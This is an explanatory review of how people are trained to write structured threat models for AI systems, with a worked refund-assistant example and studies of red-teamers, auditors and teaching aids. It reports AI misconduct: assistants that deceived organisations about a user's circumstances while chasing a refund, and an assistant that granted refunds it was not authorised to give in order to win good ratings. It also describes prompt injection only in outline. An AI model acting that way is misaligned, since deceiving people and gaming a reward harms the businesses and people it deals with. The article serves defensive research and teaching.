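# Training people to build structured threat models of AI systems

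## What a structured threat model is and what making one requires

Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could cause harm. It developed in software security, where engineers use it to find flaws while they can still change a design, and people who test AI systems have since adopted it. A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, how it would happen, and what could prevent it. A threat model is structured when its makers follow a set procedure and fill in fixed fields, so that other people can check it and compare it with others. Writing a good one takes skill. It is harder to say which kinds of teaching build that skill, and much of the relevant research comes from the older fields of software security, intelligence analysis, financial auditing, safety engineering and medicine.

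Definitions of "threat model" differ mainly in scope. NIST, the American standards agency, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. The *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, defines a threat model as a structured representation of everything that affects an application's security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adapts the idea to AI and uses the term more narrowly, for one system, one vulnerability and the setting in which it might matter. It helps to distinguish a threat, which is a single scenario, from a threat model, which is the document that collects the threats to one system.

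Red-teamers are one of two groups who need threat models. They try to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the military through cybersecurity to AI, and describes its original purpose as an exercise in critical thinking. No team can try every attack, so red-teamers use a threat model to choose among them. The threat they focus on determines which tools they get and what they can find. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives them lockpicks, while one worried about people talking their way in gives them personnel files, and the bank learns little from either test about the other danger. The threat model also defines what counts as a failure. For example, an invented court ruling is harmful when a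 chatbot offers it as legal advice, but not when a novelist asked for it.

An auditor judges, with some independence from the developer, whether a system and its safeguards meet stated claims or standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. The law can define the job more narrowly. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that, under two statutes California's governor signed in September 2026, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work.

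An auditor usually arrives after the developer has made its claims and run its tests, and has to judge whether those claims cover the real risks. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its assistant resisted every attempt by outsiders to manipulate it. The auditor could verify that claim, but would need an independent list of what could go wrong to notice that nobody tested what happens when honest customers confuse the assistant. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including pursuit of the wrong goal), theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. If a developer's threat model omits one of these categories, the auditor knows to start by asking about it.

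### The fields

Seven fields are enough to describe most threats to an AI system. The first is the asset or harm, which is what someone stands to lose, whether money, private data, health or something less tangible. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, advises analysts to start with the harm and work backwards to the routes that lead to it, because starting with clever attacks is less likely to produce findings that matter in the real world.

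The second field is the actor, who may be an outsider, an ordinary user, an insider such as an employee, or the AI system itself. The field can also record that the harm would be accidental. Next come the actor's access, skills and resources. Threat models in software security have long included these details. *ThreatGPT* (2025), a framework for threat modelling with AI tools, has the analyst record an attacker's motivation, resources, expertise and level of access, along with the system's entry points. Teams that test computer networks go further and imitate the goals and habits of particular attackers, which AI red teams often neglect to do, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025).

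The path is the chain of steps from the actor to the harm. Every step has to be possible in this particular system, a requirement that vague worries tend to fail. The next field, the existing safeguard, is whatever already stands in the way. The assumptions field lists what the analyst has taken for granted that must be true for the threat to be real. Brundage and colleagues similarly want findings in audit reports to state their assumptions and to lapse when those stop holding, since a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The last field is the test that would confirm or refute the threat.

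Microsoft's red team uses a shorter scheme, which it calls an ontology (a fixed list of the kinds of thing that a description must contain). Its parts are:

- the System, meaning the whole model or application under test
- the Actor
- the Tactics, Techniques and Procedures, which are the broad stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the steps needed to reproduce it
- the Weakness that makes the attack possible
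- the Impact

A diagram of the scheme also includes Mitigation. The team based the scheme on its experience. By October 2024, it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

Much of Microsoft's scheme maps onto the seven fields. Impact is the harm, the tactics and procedures are the path, and Weakness is the reason the path is open. The actor field differs, because Microsoft's Actor is always a person whom the testers imitate. That person needn't be hostile. In one of the team's cases, the Actor is a distressed user, and the impact is possible damage to that user's mental health. But the scheme has no obvious place for a system that causes harm by pursuing the wrong goal. CSET's table of example threats, which has a column for "Human Actors", has the same gap.

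Mitigation also differs from an existing safeguard. At Microsoft, a product team develops the remedy after the red team finds the risk, but an analyst needs to know which defences are already in place, because the path has to get past them. The ontology leaves out assumptions and tests. That makes sense for a team describing attacks it has carried out, where the Procedure doubles as a record of the test, but someone writing before any testing needs both. Bullwinkel and colleagues invite other teams to treat the scheme as modular and add to it.

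### An example: the refund assistant

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customer emails. It can read incoming messages, look up orders and issue refunds of up to £100 without asking anyone; larger sums go to staff. After each exchange the customer gives a satisfaction rating, and the developer periodically adjusts the assistant to raise the average. Three threats to this imaginary system look like this:

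| Field | Outsider | Accident | The system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset or harm | The shop pays refunds that it does not owe | The shop pays the same refund twice | The shop pays many claims that its policy excludes |
| Actor | A dishonest stranger | An honest customer; nobody intends harm | The assistant, in pursuit of high ratings |
| Access and ability | Can send email; needs no technical training | Can send email | Can issue refunds up to the limit |
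| Path | The assistant treats text in a message as an instruction and pays | The customer writes twice about one order, and the assistant handles two claims | Refunds please customers, so adjustment for ratings makes the assistant more generous than the policy |
| Existing safeguard | £100 limit; order lookup | Record of past refunds | £100 limit |
| Assumptions | The assistant can pay without proof that the sender owns the order | The assistant does not check the record before it pays | Ratings affect the assistant's behaviour; nobody compares refunds with the policy |
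| Test | In a copy with no real money, send invalid claims and count the payments | Send pairs of messages about one order and count double payments | Give identical excluded claims to versions adjusted and not adjusted for ratings, and compare refund rates |

The third column requires only that the developer reward a number that a bad refund also raises; the assistant doesn't have to want anything. Thin, second-hand evidence suggests that this can happen in practice. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, relaying a report by Barbara Booth for CNBC, mentions a customer service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. The direction of the harm depends on the target. Small (2026), in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, observes that companies that measure success by deflecting customers end up trapping them in loops. Under that target, the threat to write down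 would be the refusal of refunds that the shop owes.

*How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested how far six assistants would go to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claim window had closed. Simulated recipients answered their emails. One assistant, Fable 5.1, told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, invented excuses for why the user couldn't complete the bank's identity checks. However, the user had told the assistants to try everything, and as TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* points out, Vals AI tested each model only once, in one scenario. The result shows that such behaviour is possible, which is enough to justify a row in a threat model, but it doesn't show how often to expect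 it.

### The skills involved

Filling in that table takes several abilities, and a person can be good at one and poor at another. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what system is being studied, how it could fail, what to do about it, and whether the analysis was good enough. Dividing the work further is useful for teaching.

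The first step is to describe the system. A course chapter from the University of Wisconsin has students identify the users, the active components, the data and the trust boundaries, which are the points where information passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In the refund assistant, the incoming email crosses such a boundary. An analyst who describes only the language model, and not the payment tool or the record of past refunds, will miss most of the entries in the table.

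Generating threats means producing candidates from imagination, from a catalogue (a ready-made list of threats or failures), or with a method such as Microsoft's STRIDE, in which the analyst checks each part of a system diagram against six kinds of threat. Stating the path, meaning the steps by which a threat would occur, is a separate task. "Someone could abuse the refund system" is a candidate threat with no path, and nobody can test it or defend against it until someone writes down those steps.

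Discarding invalid threats requires knowing what the system can do. For example, the refund assistant can't redirect parcels because it has no means of changing an address. In a less obvious example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger models can often read text in unusual encodings but smaller ones often cannot, so a team that tests a small model for instructions hidden in such text is probably wasting its time.

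The ranking of threats determines which ones get attention, and OWASP notes that threat modelling typically produces a prioritised list of improvements as well as the model. A crude way to rank a threat is to multiply how often it would occur by what it would cost each time. If an analyst guesses that in a month the outsider obtains 10 refunds of £90, muddled correspondence leads to 30 double payments of £40, and the pursuit of ratings leads to 400 undue refunds of £20, the expected losses are £900, £1,200 and £8,000. The third threat ranks first, although each refund is far below the £100 limit. If the correct figure were 40 undue refunds rather than 400, the loss would be £800 and the same threat would rank last. One wrong guess can often change a ranking this much, which is a good reason to write the guesses down.

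The remaining skill is turning a threat into a test, especially stating beforehand what result would count as evidence against the threat. One attempt is rarely enough with AI systems, because the same input can produce different outputs. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Even 50 attempts can miss a problem. If the attempts are independent, a system that fails about 6 per cent of the time has roughly a one in twenty chance of passing all of them.

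### Why there is no answer key

Threat modelling is an ill-defined task: it has no single right answer and no agreed test of completeness. A student can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but has no comparable way to check whether a list of eleven threats to the refund assistant is missing a twelfth. Two competent analysts may also divide the same system differently, one by component and the other by type of victim, and both may be right. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists "Perfect Representation" among the habits to avoid, on the grounds that no single view is ideal and a second one may show different problems.

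AI makes this worse in three ways. New capabilities can bring kinds of harm that no existing list contains, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count discovering these among a red team's tasks. They also consider many AI harms more subjective than most security flaws, since people can disagree about whether a reply was harmful, while engineers can usually reproduce and explain a security flaw. The system also keeps changing, and their last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

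Some questions in the task, however, have definite answers, such as whether the refund assistant can change a delivery address or whether a test produced a double payment. Judges can check each threat on a list, but they have much more trouble with threats that are missing from it.

### Measuring whether someone is good at it

Research on training needs scores, and the usual pair is precision and recall. Precision is the share of the threats a person lists that are valid. Recall is the share of the threats on a reference list that the person finds, where the reference list is the set of valid threats, usually drawn up by experts, against which researchers score a threat model. Suppose a learner lists 20 threats, 16 of them valid, and the reference list has 40 threats, including those 16. Then

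precision = 16 / 20 = 0.8

recall = 16 / 40 = 0.4

Most of the threats the learner lists are valid, but the learner misses more than half of those on the reference list. Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A cautious person who lists only five threats, all of them on the 40-item reference list, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.125. Someone who copies out a catalogue of 100 threats and matches 30 of the 40 has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.75. Which of them did better depends on the job. Invalid threats waste a red-teamer's testing time, while missing threats matter more to an auditor looking for gaps in a developer's claims.

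Recall depends on how complete the experts' reference list is. Suppose that 4 of the learner's 16 valid threats are ones that the experts missed. Recall drops to 12 / 40, or 0.3. Precision stays at 0.8 if the scorers judge each threat on its merits, but falls to 0.6 if they accept only threats on the list. Scoring only against the list therefore penalizes the originality that red-teaming needs. Neither measure shows whether the learner stated the path clearly, ranked the threats sensibly or devised a usable test, so researchers have to rely on experts' ratings for those.

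To compare two ways of teaching, researchers often report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within them. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. If trained people find 16 threats on average, untrained people find 12, and the standard deviation in each group is 8, the effect size is (16 − 12) / 8 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person then finds more threats than about 69 per cent of untrained people. For effect sizes of 0.2 and 0.8, the figures would be about 58 and 79 per cent.

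Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scoring scales, but it can mislead. In a class of very similar students, with a standard deviation of 4, the same gain of four threats gives an effect size of 1.0, even though these students learned no more than those in a more varied class. Small studies also give imprecise estimates. With 20 people in each group, an observed effect of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with a very large benefit or none.

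### Ways of teaching

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution and the reason for each step. The refund table would become one if it also gave the reason for each cell's contents. Teachers can combine worked examples with fading, which means removing steps from successive examples until the learner does the whole task alone. They can also add self-explanation, in which learners state for themselves why a step is right.

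Practice is doing the task, or part of it, oneself: here, writing threats for a system that one has not seen analysed.

Feedback is information about how well the learner did. Outcome feedback gives only a score or verdict, such as "recall 0.4", while explanatory feedback gives the reasons an answer was right, wrong or incomplete.

Guided reflection means using set questions to review one's own analysis, during the task or after it. One such question is "Which of your assumptions would be the most damaging if it were false?"

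All of these aim at transfer, the use of a trained skill on a task different from the one used in training. Moving from the refund assistant to one that books hotel rooms would be near transfer, because the tasks are similar. Moving from there to an AI system that writes and runs code in a research laboratory would be much farther transfer.

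## How AI red-teamers and auditors are prepared today

Organisations that test AI systems mostly look for people who already have useful knowledge, then give them written instructions. Published accounts from companies, interviewers and practitioners mention worked examples, supervised practice and feedback much less often. These accounts are patchy, partly because non-disclosure agreements often hide the work, as Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*. They proposed a research workshop on the subject and asked, among other things, how companies select red-teamers.

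### Who gets chosen

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups of red-teamers, who differ in pay, expertise and their relationship with the organiser. Hired specialists, such as security analysts and doctors, handle high-stakes evaluations. Contractors from outsourcing firms typically follow structured guidelines for an hourly or per-task rate. Crowdworkers take single tasks on platforms such as Prolific, often with little expertise at first. Volunteers take part out of interest or to learn, as many did in a public challenge at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. These people need different teaching. For example, a doctor who knows which medical advice is dangerous may never have thought about how an attacker would reach the model, while a security analyst may understand the attack but not know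 which advice is dangerous.

Microsoft's red team called in specialists when neither its own staff nor a language model could assess a reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in early 2025 that models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their paper also stresses knowledge of other languages and cultures, and the emotional intelligence to tell how a reply might affect its reader. It doesn't describe how Microsoft trains its operators in these skills or in threat modelling.

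OpenAI has used outside experts since at least early 2022, when they tested its image generator DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), threat modelling comes before the testing. Internal teams set the first priorities based on what they know of the model's abilities, and the company then chooses testers with relevant knowledge, perhaps of natural science, a language or a region's politics. These outside testers can refine or add to the priorities. OpenAI expects that people will need to know more to judge the output of more capable models.

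The drawback of this order is that the first list of threats influences who is recruited to question it. If the staff of the shop in the refund example thought only of fraud, they would recruit security specialists, and perhaps nobody on the team would think of an honest customer who writes twice about the same order. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes the external red-teamers as domain experts. Knowing a subject well helps people judge whether an answer is dangerous, but it doesn't guarantee that they are good at imagining how a system could fail.

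For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it. More than half had less than a year's experience. One company recruited particularly aggressive users to act as attackers alongside its professional testers. Asked whom the work was supposed to protect, interviewees gave vague answers, ranging from people who believe things easily to teenagers to "only consumers" of one firm's shopping platform. Someone who can't say who stands to lose will struggle to fill in the first field of a threat model.

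Two of the 17 participants worked for outside red-teaming firms, the closest the study comes to including auditors. An outsourced red-teamer recalled that leaders had ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. An auditor needs enough standing to refuse such an order, and training in threat modelling can't provide that standing. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and referrals and relied on their descriptions of their own work, so the study doesn't show how common any of this is, in China or elsewhere.

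### What the briefing contains

OpenAI's instructions to outside testers may describe the model and its safeguards, explain the testing interface, list priority areas and set out how to record results. Many briefings contain much less. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and the rest on automated attackers. People usually received an objective, often a list of prohibited actions, and sometimes suggested topics or methods of attack. One set of instructions asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories. Some never defined harm, while others gave criteria for every category of harm. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises looking for the same harm in the same system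 could therefore have almost entirely different instructions.

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences matter, using AI agents in place of human red-teamers. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same automated attacker and collected 22,500 attacks on five AI models, of which 20,812 gave usable results. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

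| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without explicit definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The first two rows are weak support for teaching people with examples, even though an example gives the reader something to copy. People may respond quite differently from models. The researchers suspect that formal definitions of harm triggered the models' safety refusals, which people don't have. Some of the five original documents had examples and the others didn't, so any other difference between the two groups could also explain the gap. And the success rate counts attacks that worked, whether or not they would matter in practice, so it is a poor measure of whether the attacker considered the right threats.

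The review of real instructions is more useful for human teams. Feffer and colleagues argue that if testers find few harms of a certain kind, the result reflects the testers' instructions as well as the system. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked for a social media platform where an AI comments on users' posts. The interviewee's four-person team divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Whoever wrote that list had in effect made the team's threat model, and the team had no occasion to ask what was missing.

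Ready-made test data can narrow a team's view in the same way. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) distinguishes practitioners who write their own red-teaming datasets from those who apply existing ones unchanged. Writing a dataset gives practitioners more control but takes more resources. A team that tests the refund assistant with another team's prompts also adopts the other team's ideas about what could go wrong, and the prompts probably won't mention refunds.

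### The case for more rigorous threat modelling

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper written mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI red teams seldom do rigorous threat modelling. It lists several common failures. Teams test the model alone and ignore the software around it. They overlook easier routes to the same harm, such as when they work hard to make a chatbot reveal something a web search would turn up. Some speculate about attackers without checking what real attackers do, and some never state their threat model. Researchers also pursue small gains in attack success rates when they should care more about the consequences of a successful attack.

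Part of the evidence comes from a review of 99 published papers on AI red teams and 69 on teams that attack conventional computer systems. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team and its client would normally agree on goals and scope. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do, because a researcher who writes up a new attack has little reason to describe the planning meeting. Microsoft and OpenAI both say that they consider possible harms before testing begins. The claim that AI red teams skip this planning is therefore more convincing for academic research on attacks than for the large companies' own teams, whose planning outsiders rarely see.

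The remedies come from cybersecurity. A team should write down a specific threat model and stick to it. It should base its attacker profiles on records of real attacks and data from the system itself, and update them often. It should start with the weaknesses that are likely to be exploited and would cause serious harm. Before starting, the team and its client should agree on rules of engagement that cover the scope, the threat model, forbidden actions and how results will be reported.

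Those rules matter partly because a test can cause harm. The refund example assumed a copy of the system with no real money. If that copy can still email real customers or draws on the shop's real payment account, a successful test hurts someone. A threat model that covers only the finished product omits this risk, so the analyst should also describe the test environment as a separate system, with its own connections and safeguards.

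Majumdar and colleagues want red-teamers to look further still, at the people and decisions around a system from its conception to its retirement. They divide its life into seven stages and suggest questions for each. At the start, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how the project might affect different groups. During design it would ask how users might come to depend on the system too much, and after launch whether anyone would notice a slow change in the system's behaviour. In the refund example, this approach could expose the danger of rewarding high satisfaction ratings before anything was built, while someone who began by attacking the finished assistant might never ask how the developer adjusts it.

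In one of Microsoft's cases, the red team examined an AI application that processed video and found that an outdated component unrelated to AI could let an attacker use a doctored file to reach internal systems. Testing the AI model alone would have missed the flaw. Red-teaming can also start too late to influence a product's design. Ren and colleagues found that it often begins when the product is finished and about to go on sale.

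However, looking beyond the model takes a wider range of people. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the system's field work alongside engineers. Citing other researchers, they also report that most company red-teamers have limited knowledge of languages, law, history or ethics. Their framework offers many good questions, but they present no trial in which teams that used it found more problems than teams that didn't.

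*From Firewalls to Frontiers* responds to people who doubt that security methods suit AI at all. As the paper summarises their view, AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders who find faults. They also believe that treating AI as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. The paper replies that attackers take whichever way in is easiest, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the ordinary software.

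That is a good answer when there is an attacker. It is much less convincing when a chatbot makes a distressed user feel worse, or when an assistant overpays customers to raise its ratings, because no attacker is choosing how to break in. The paper partly accepts this. It advises teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about harms to people's minds and relationships, and suggests comparing systems that act against their developers' intentions with insider threats, such as disloyal employees. Majumdar and colleagues, who also favour borrowing from cybersecurity, concede that its methods may not work for systems whose behaviour is probabilistic and tied to social conditions.

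The objection applies more to security's standard templates than to the practice of writing threat models. It also suggests that learners taught only with security examples may come to expect an adversary in every row of a threat model.

### What teaching there is

More organisations now need people who can do this work. Microsoft's team found that the growing number of AI products had made fully manual testing impractical, so it built software to generate attacks and score the replies. Skilled people are still needed. Eleven of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools. In a survey the same researchers cite, 98 per cent of leading experts on artificial general intelligence agreed at least somewhat that the companies trying to build it should commission outside audits and external red teams. California's new audit statutes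 will probably increase demand for auditors as well.

Red-teaming was formally taught before it was applied to AI. After a series of intelligence failures, the United States Army set up the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, which Majumdar and colleagues credit with turning an improvised practice into a systematic method. It taught officers and officials to challenge assumptions, consider other points of view and bring contrarian thinking into planning. This training resembles guided reflection more than hacking lessons, and it would suit an AI auditor who has to question a developer's claims. However, the account of the programme does not include any measure of what its students learned.

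In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a workshop for 20 to 30 academics and practitioners, with 45 minutes of red-teaming in five and a quarter hours of activities. Participants would first get a brief introduction to prompt injection, which means inserting instructions that override a model's original ones, by playing an online game in which they try to extract a secret password. Small groups, arranged by expertise, would then try to provoke harmful behaviour from a popular chatbot and write a one-page report.

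This exercise gives participants practice and produces something to discuss, but it has no step in which the groups decide who could be harmed, and how, before they type the first prompt. The event was a research meeting and wasn't expected to certify anyone. Still, the organisers modelled the report on the open-ended assignments that expert red-teamers receive, so the missing step is a little worrying.

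Microsoft's guidance on distressed users is closer to teaching material. The draft, which the red team was preparing with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, included background for setting up a scenario, examples that distinguish acceptable replies from risky ones, and possible harms graded by severity. A learner could judge a reply, then compare that judgement with the guidance for simple feedback. If each example came with reasons, the guidance would start to resemble a set of worked examples.

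In their 2025 essay on automation, Zhang and colleagues complain that companies treat human testers as a cost to reduce, when automation could help testers improve. They suggest training newcomers on mild content first, then on progressively more disturbing material. This might help people cope with the work, but coping is a different skill from analysing a system. The essay relies heavily on the history of content moderation, where workers gradually built up knowledge of subjects like terrorism, but pressure to work faster without more support contributed to high turnover. That history makes a reasonable case for investing in people, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of the training they propose.

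Practitioners and researchers took up the problem again in April 2026 at the HEARTS workshop in Barcelona, part of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The workshop's page, *HEARTS @ CHI 2026* (2026), lists organisers from universities, Google and Microsoft, among others, and gives the aim as expanding red-teaming while protecting the expertise and well-being of the people who do it. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) mentions scenario libraries, role prompts for red-teamers and ways to calibrate automated tests against experts' judgement as possible work for participants.

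One submission, Han and E's *Scaling Human-Centered AI Red Teaming*, treated teaching as the central problem. Han and E write that current workflows give red-teamers little support for learning or for calibrating their judgement over time. They propose building feedback, reflection and progression into each exercise so that red-teamers learn from it. The submission is a statement of interest and presents no data. Han and E hoped to learn at the workshop, among other things, how organisations currently train their evaluators.

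Judging whether such preparation works requires a measure of success, and Zhang and colleagues note in their 2025 essay that red-teaming has no standard one. Interviews and company reports are good evidence of what people do on the job and which skills experienced teams value, but researchers can't use them to separate the effect of training from other factors. A team that finds many faults may be well trained, or it may have had an easy target, plenty of time or an unusually good briefing. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give similar people the same system to examine and vary only how they prepare.

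## Experiments with people who look for faults in AI systems

No experiment seems to have compared ways of teaching people to write threat models of AI systems. A search of the research-paper repository arXiv for trials of red-teaming instruction since 2025 found none with human learners. The closest research is on software that suggests possible harms, workshops in which teenagers audited AI, and games in which one person plants a fault in a model for another to find.

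These studies often don't measure lasting skill at threat modelling. People may list more harms while a tool is suggesting them but do no better once it's gone. They may also get very good at making a chatbot misbehave without getting better at deciding which misbehaviour would matter.

### Tools that suggest harms

Farsight is a tool for people who build AI features by writing prompts (instructions to a language model). It shows reports of past AI incidents related to the feature. It also generates an editable list of possible uses, the people each use could affect and the harms they could suffer.

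*Farsight* (2024) describes a trial with 42 people recruited at Google who look for faults in AI systems. Each participant first worked alone for up to ten minutes, listing harms from a feature that summarises emails. They then spent up to 25 minutes using one of three aids to do the same for a feature that detects toxic text. Finally, they worked alone again, on a feature that summarises articles. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each aid: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a list of 20 categories.

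In the final task, people who had used Farsight listed on average 2.42 more harms than they had at the start, and people who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the guide's users had as much practice. However, three of the guide's users listed fewer harms the second time, and the researchers suspect that the guide had tired them. The effect sizes for the two tools, 1.21 and 1.27, measure change from people's own earlier performance, so they aren't comparable with effect sizes for differences between groups.

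Farsight had made its suggestions about a different feature, so participants couldn't simply copy them. Recordings of participants thinking aloud also suggest that they had learned a way to search for harms. At first, most started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the feature and for what. Farsight's users also became more likely to consider people who never use the product, and harms that lead to further harms. The written guide had similar but usually smaller effects, so it may have broadened people's thinking without lengthening their lists of harms.

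The final task came in the same session, so the trial can't show whether any of this lasted beyond it. The trial also found no change in how likely or severe the harms were, as judged by seven raters who didn't know which aid people had used. But the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings that noisy could easily hide a real improvement or decline. Participants only had to state who would suffer and how, which leaves out most of what a threat model needs, including existing safeguards and a test.

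The advantage was larger while people had the tools. They listed about four more harms than when they used the guide, but some of those were AI suggestions that participants had chosen to keep. The longer lists are useful to a team with a deadline, but they are weak evidence of the participants' own ability.

AHA! (2023), an earlier tool of the same kind as Farsight, uses a language model to write short scenarios in which a system's failures harm particular people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) groups it with other tools that use realistic examples to help people consider a wider range of consequences. These examples resemble worked examples but don't include the reasoning.

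Farsight's users rated its incident reports lower than its other features, partly because some of the incidents had little to do with their own work. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tries to fix this with a tool that ranks past incidents by how much they have in common with a new product, including its technology, users and setting. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products do different things, but both hold information that people want to keep private. Deciding whether an old failure could happen in a new system is a large part of threat modelling, so it makes sense to practise it.

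Tang and colleagues asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to draw a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks. The participants then used the tool, revised the diagram if they thought their approach had changed, and rated both versions. The ratings rose on all 11 scales, which included completeness, rigour and confidence. However, the study had no comparison group or independent scorers, and people who have just spent an hour or more improving a plan tend to think it has improved.

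The participants' criticisms of the tool may be more informative than their ratings. The researchers used these criticisms to add 13 features to the comparison between products and incidents, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. The participants could therefore notice what the tool had left out, even with its suggestions in front of them.

### Teams with and without an AI assistant

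Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied teams in ten workshops. The 54 participants took the role of developers and listed benefits, risks and remedies for either a companion chatbot or a system that helps allocate donor kidneys. Some teams could use an AI assistant that offered hints, refined and grouped ideas, and looked up real incidents.

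For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48 per cent more entries. Much of the increase came from benefits, which rose from 29 to 68. Risks, which matter most for a threat model, rose 20 per cent, from 80 to 96. Independent raters also judged the assisted teams' risks a little more plausible, at 3.86 out of 5 against 3.56. For the kidney system, risks rose only from 42 to 46, and their plausibility barely differed. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI may be of limited help where deep expertise matters. That is believable, but their raters worked in law or AI engineering and may not be able to recognise a really good point about transplants.

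Most of the risks the AI assistant suggested concerned the model's capabilities, while people more often thought of long-term effects and effects on whole systems. A team that relied on the assistant could therefore end up with a longer list that covered fewer kinds of risk. Some participants also thought the assistant could harm learning. One complained that it was "teaching them not to think", and another noticed that people became less critical of its suggestions when time was short. Most teams wanted to come up with their own ideas before consulting it, which is probably a good rule for a course too.

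The workshops also offer some evidence for set procedures, with or without AI assistance. Some teams used a Futures Wheel, in which they imagined that the system had become widespread and repeatedly asked what would happen next. Others used Empathy Mapping, in which a team chooses a person whom the system affects and records what that person would see, hear, think and feel. Both did clearly better than a blank canvas in the chatbot workshops, so the researchers dropped the blank canvas from the workshops on the kidney system. But very few teams tried each combination of system, procedure and assistance, so one unusually talkative group could have changed the results considerably.

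An earlier classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), had teams complete one of three published assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot, either a general one or one that interviewed job candidates. The researchers concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms. In both studies people had the procedure in front of them as they worked, so neither shows what they would do without it. That may not matter much to an organisation that can always supply the form, but it matters more to a red-teamer who meets a system the form's designers didn't anticipate.

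### Teenagers as auditors

Workshops with teenagers come closer to ordinary teaching, because they combine lessons, practice and discussion. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week workshop with 13 participants aged 14 and 15. The teenagers built small applications that used AI to sort inputs into categories, and wrote a factsheet on what each was supposed to do. They then tested one another's applications, moving to a new one every five minutes. For every query, they compared the expected result with the actual one, and they wrote a report at the end.

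The researchers interviewed the participants before and after the workshop and gave them auditing tasks both times. In the second interview, every participant identified possible biases and inferred problems in the data or the model's design. This is better evidence of learning than a self-rating, because participants had to perform the task. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the change could come from having seen similar questions two weeks earlier.

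In *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025), fourteen teenagers, again aged 14 and 15, audited a commercial product, the image generator behind TikTok's filters. They investigated how it changed people's apparent race, gender and age when asked for different occupations. The researchers audited the generator themselves as a check, and their counts differed slightly from the teenagers' but led to similar conclusions. The teenagers also raised age bias, which professional audits seldom examine.

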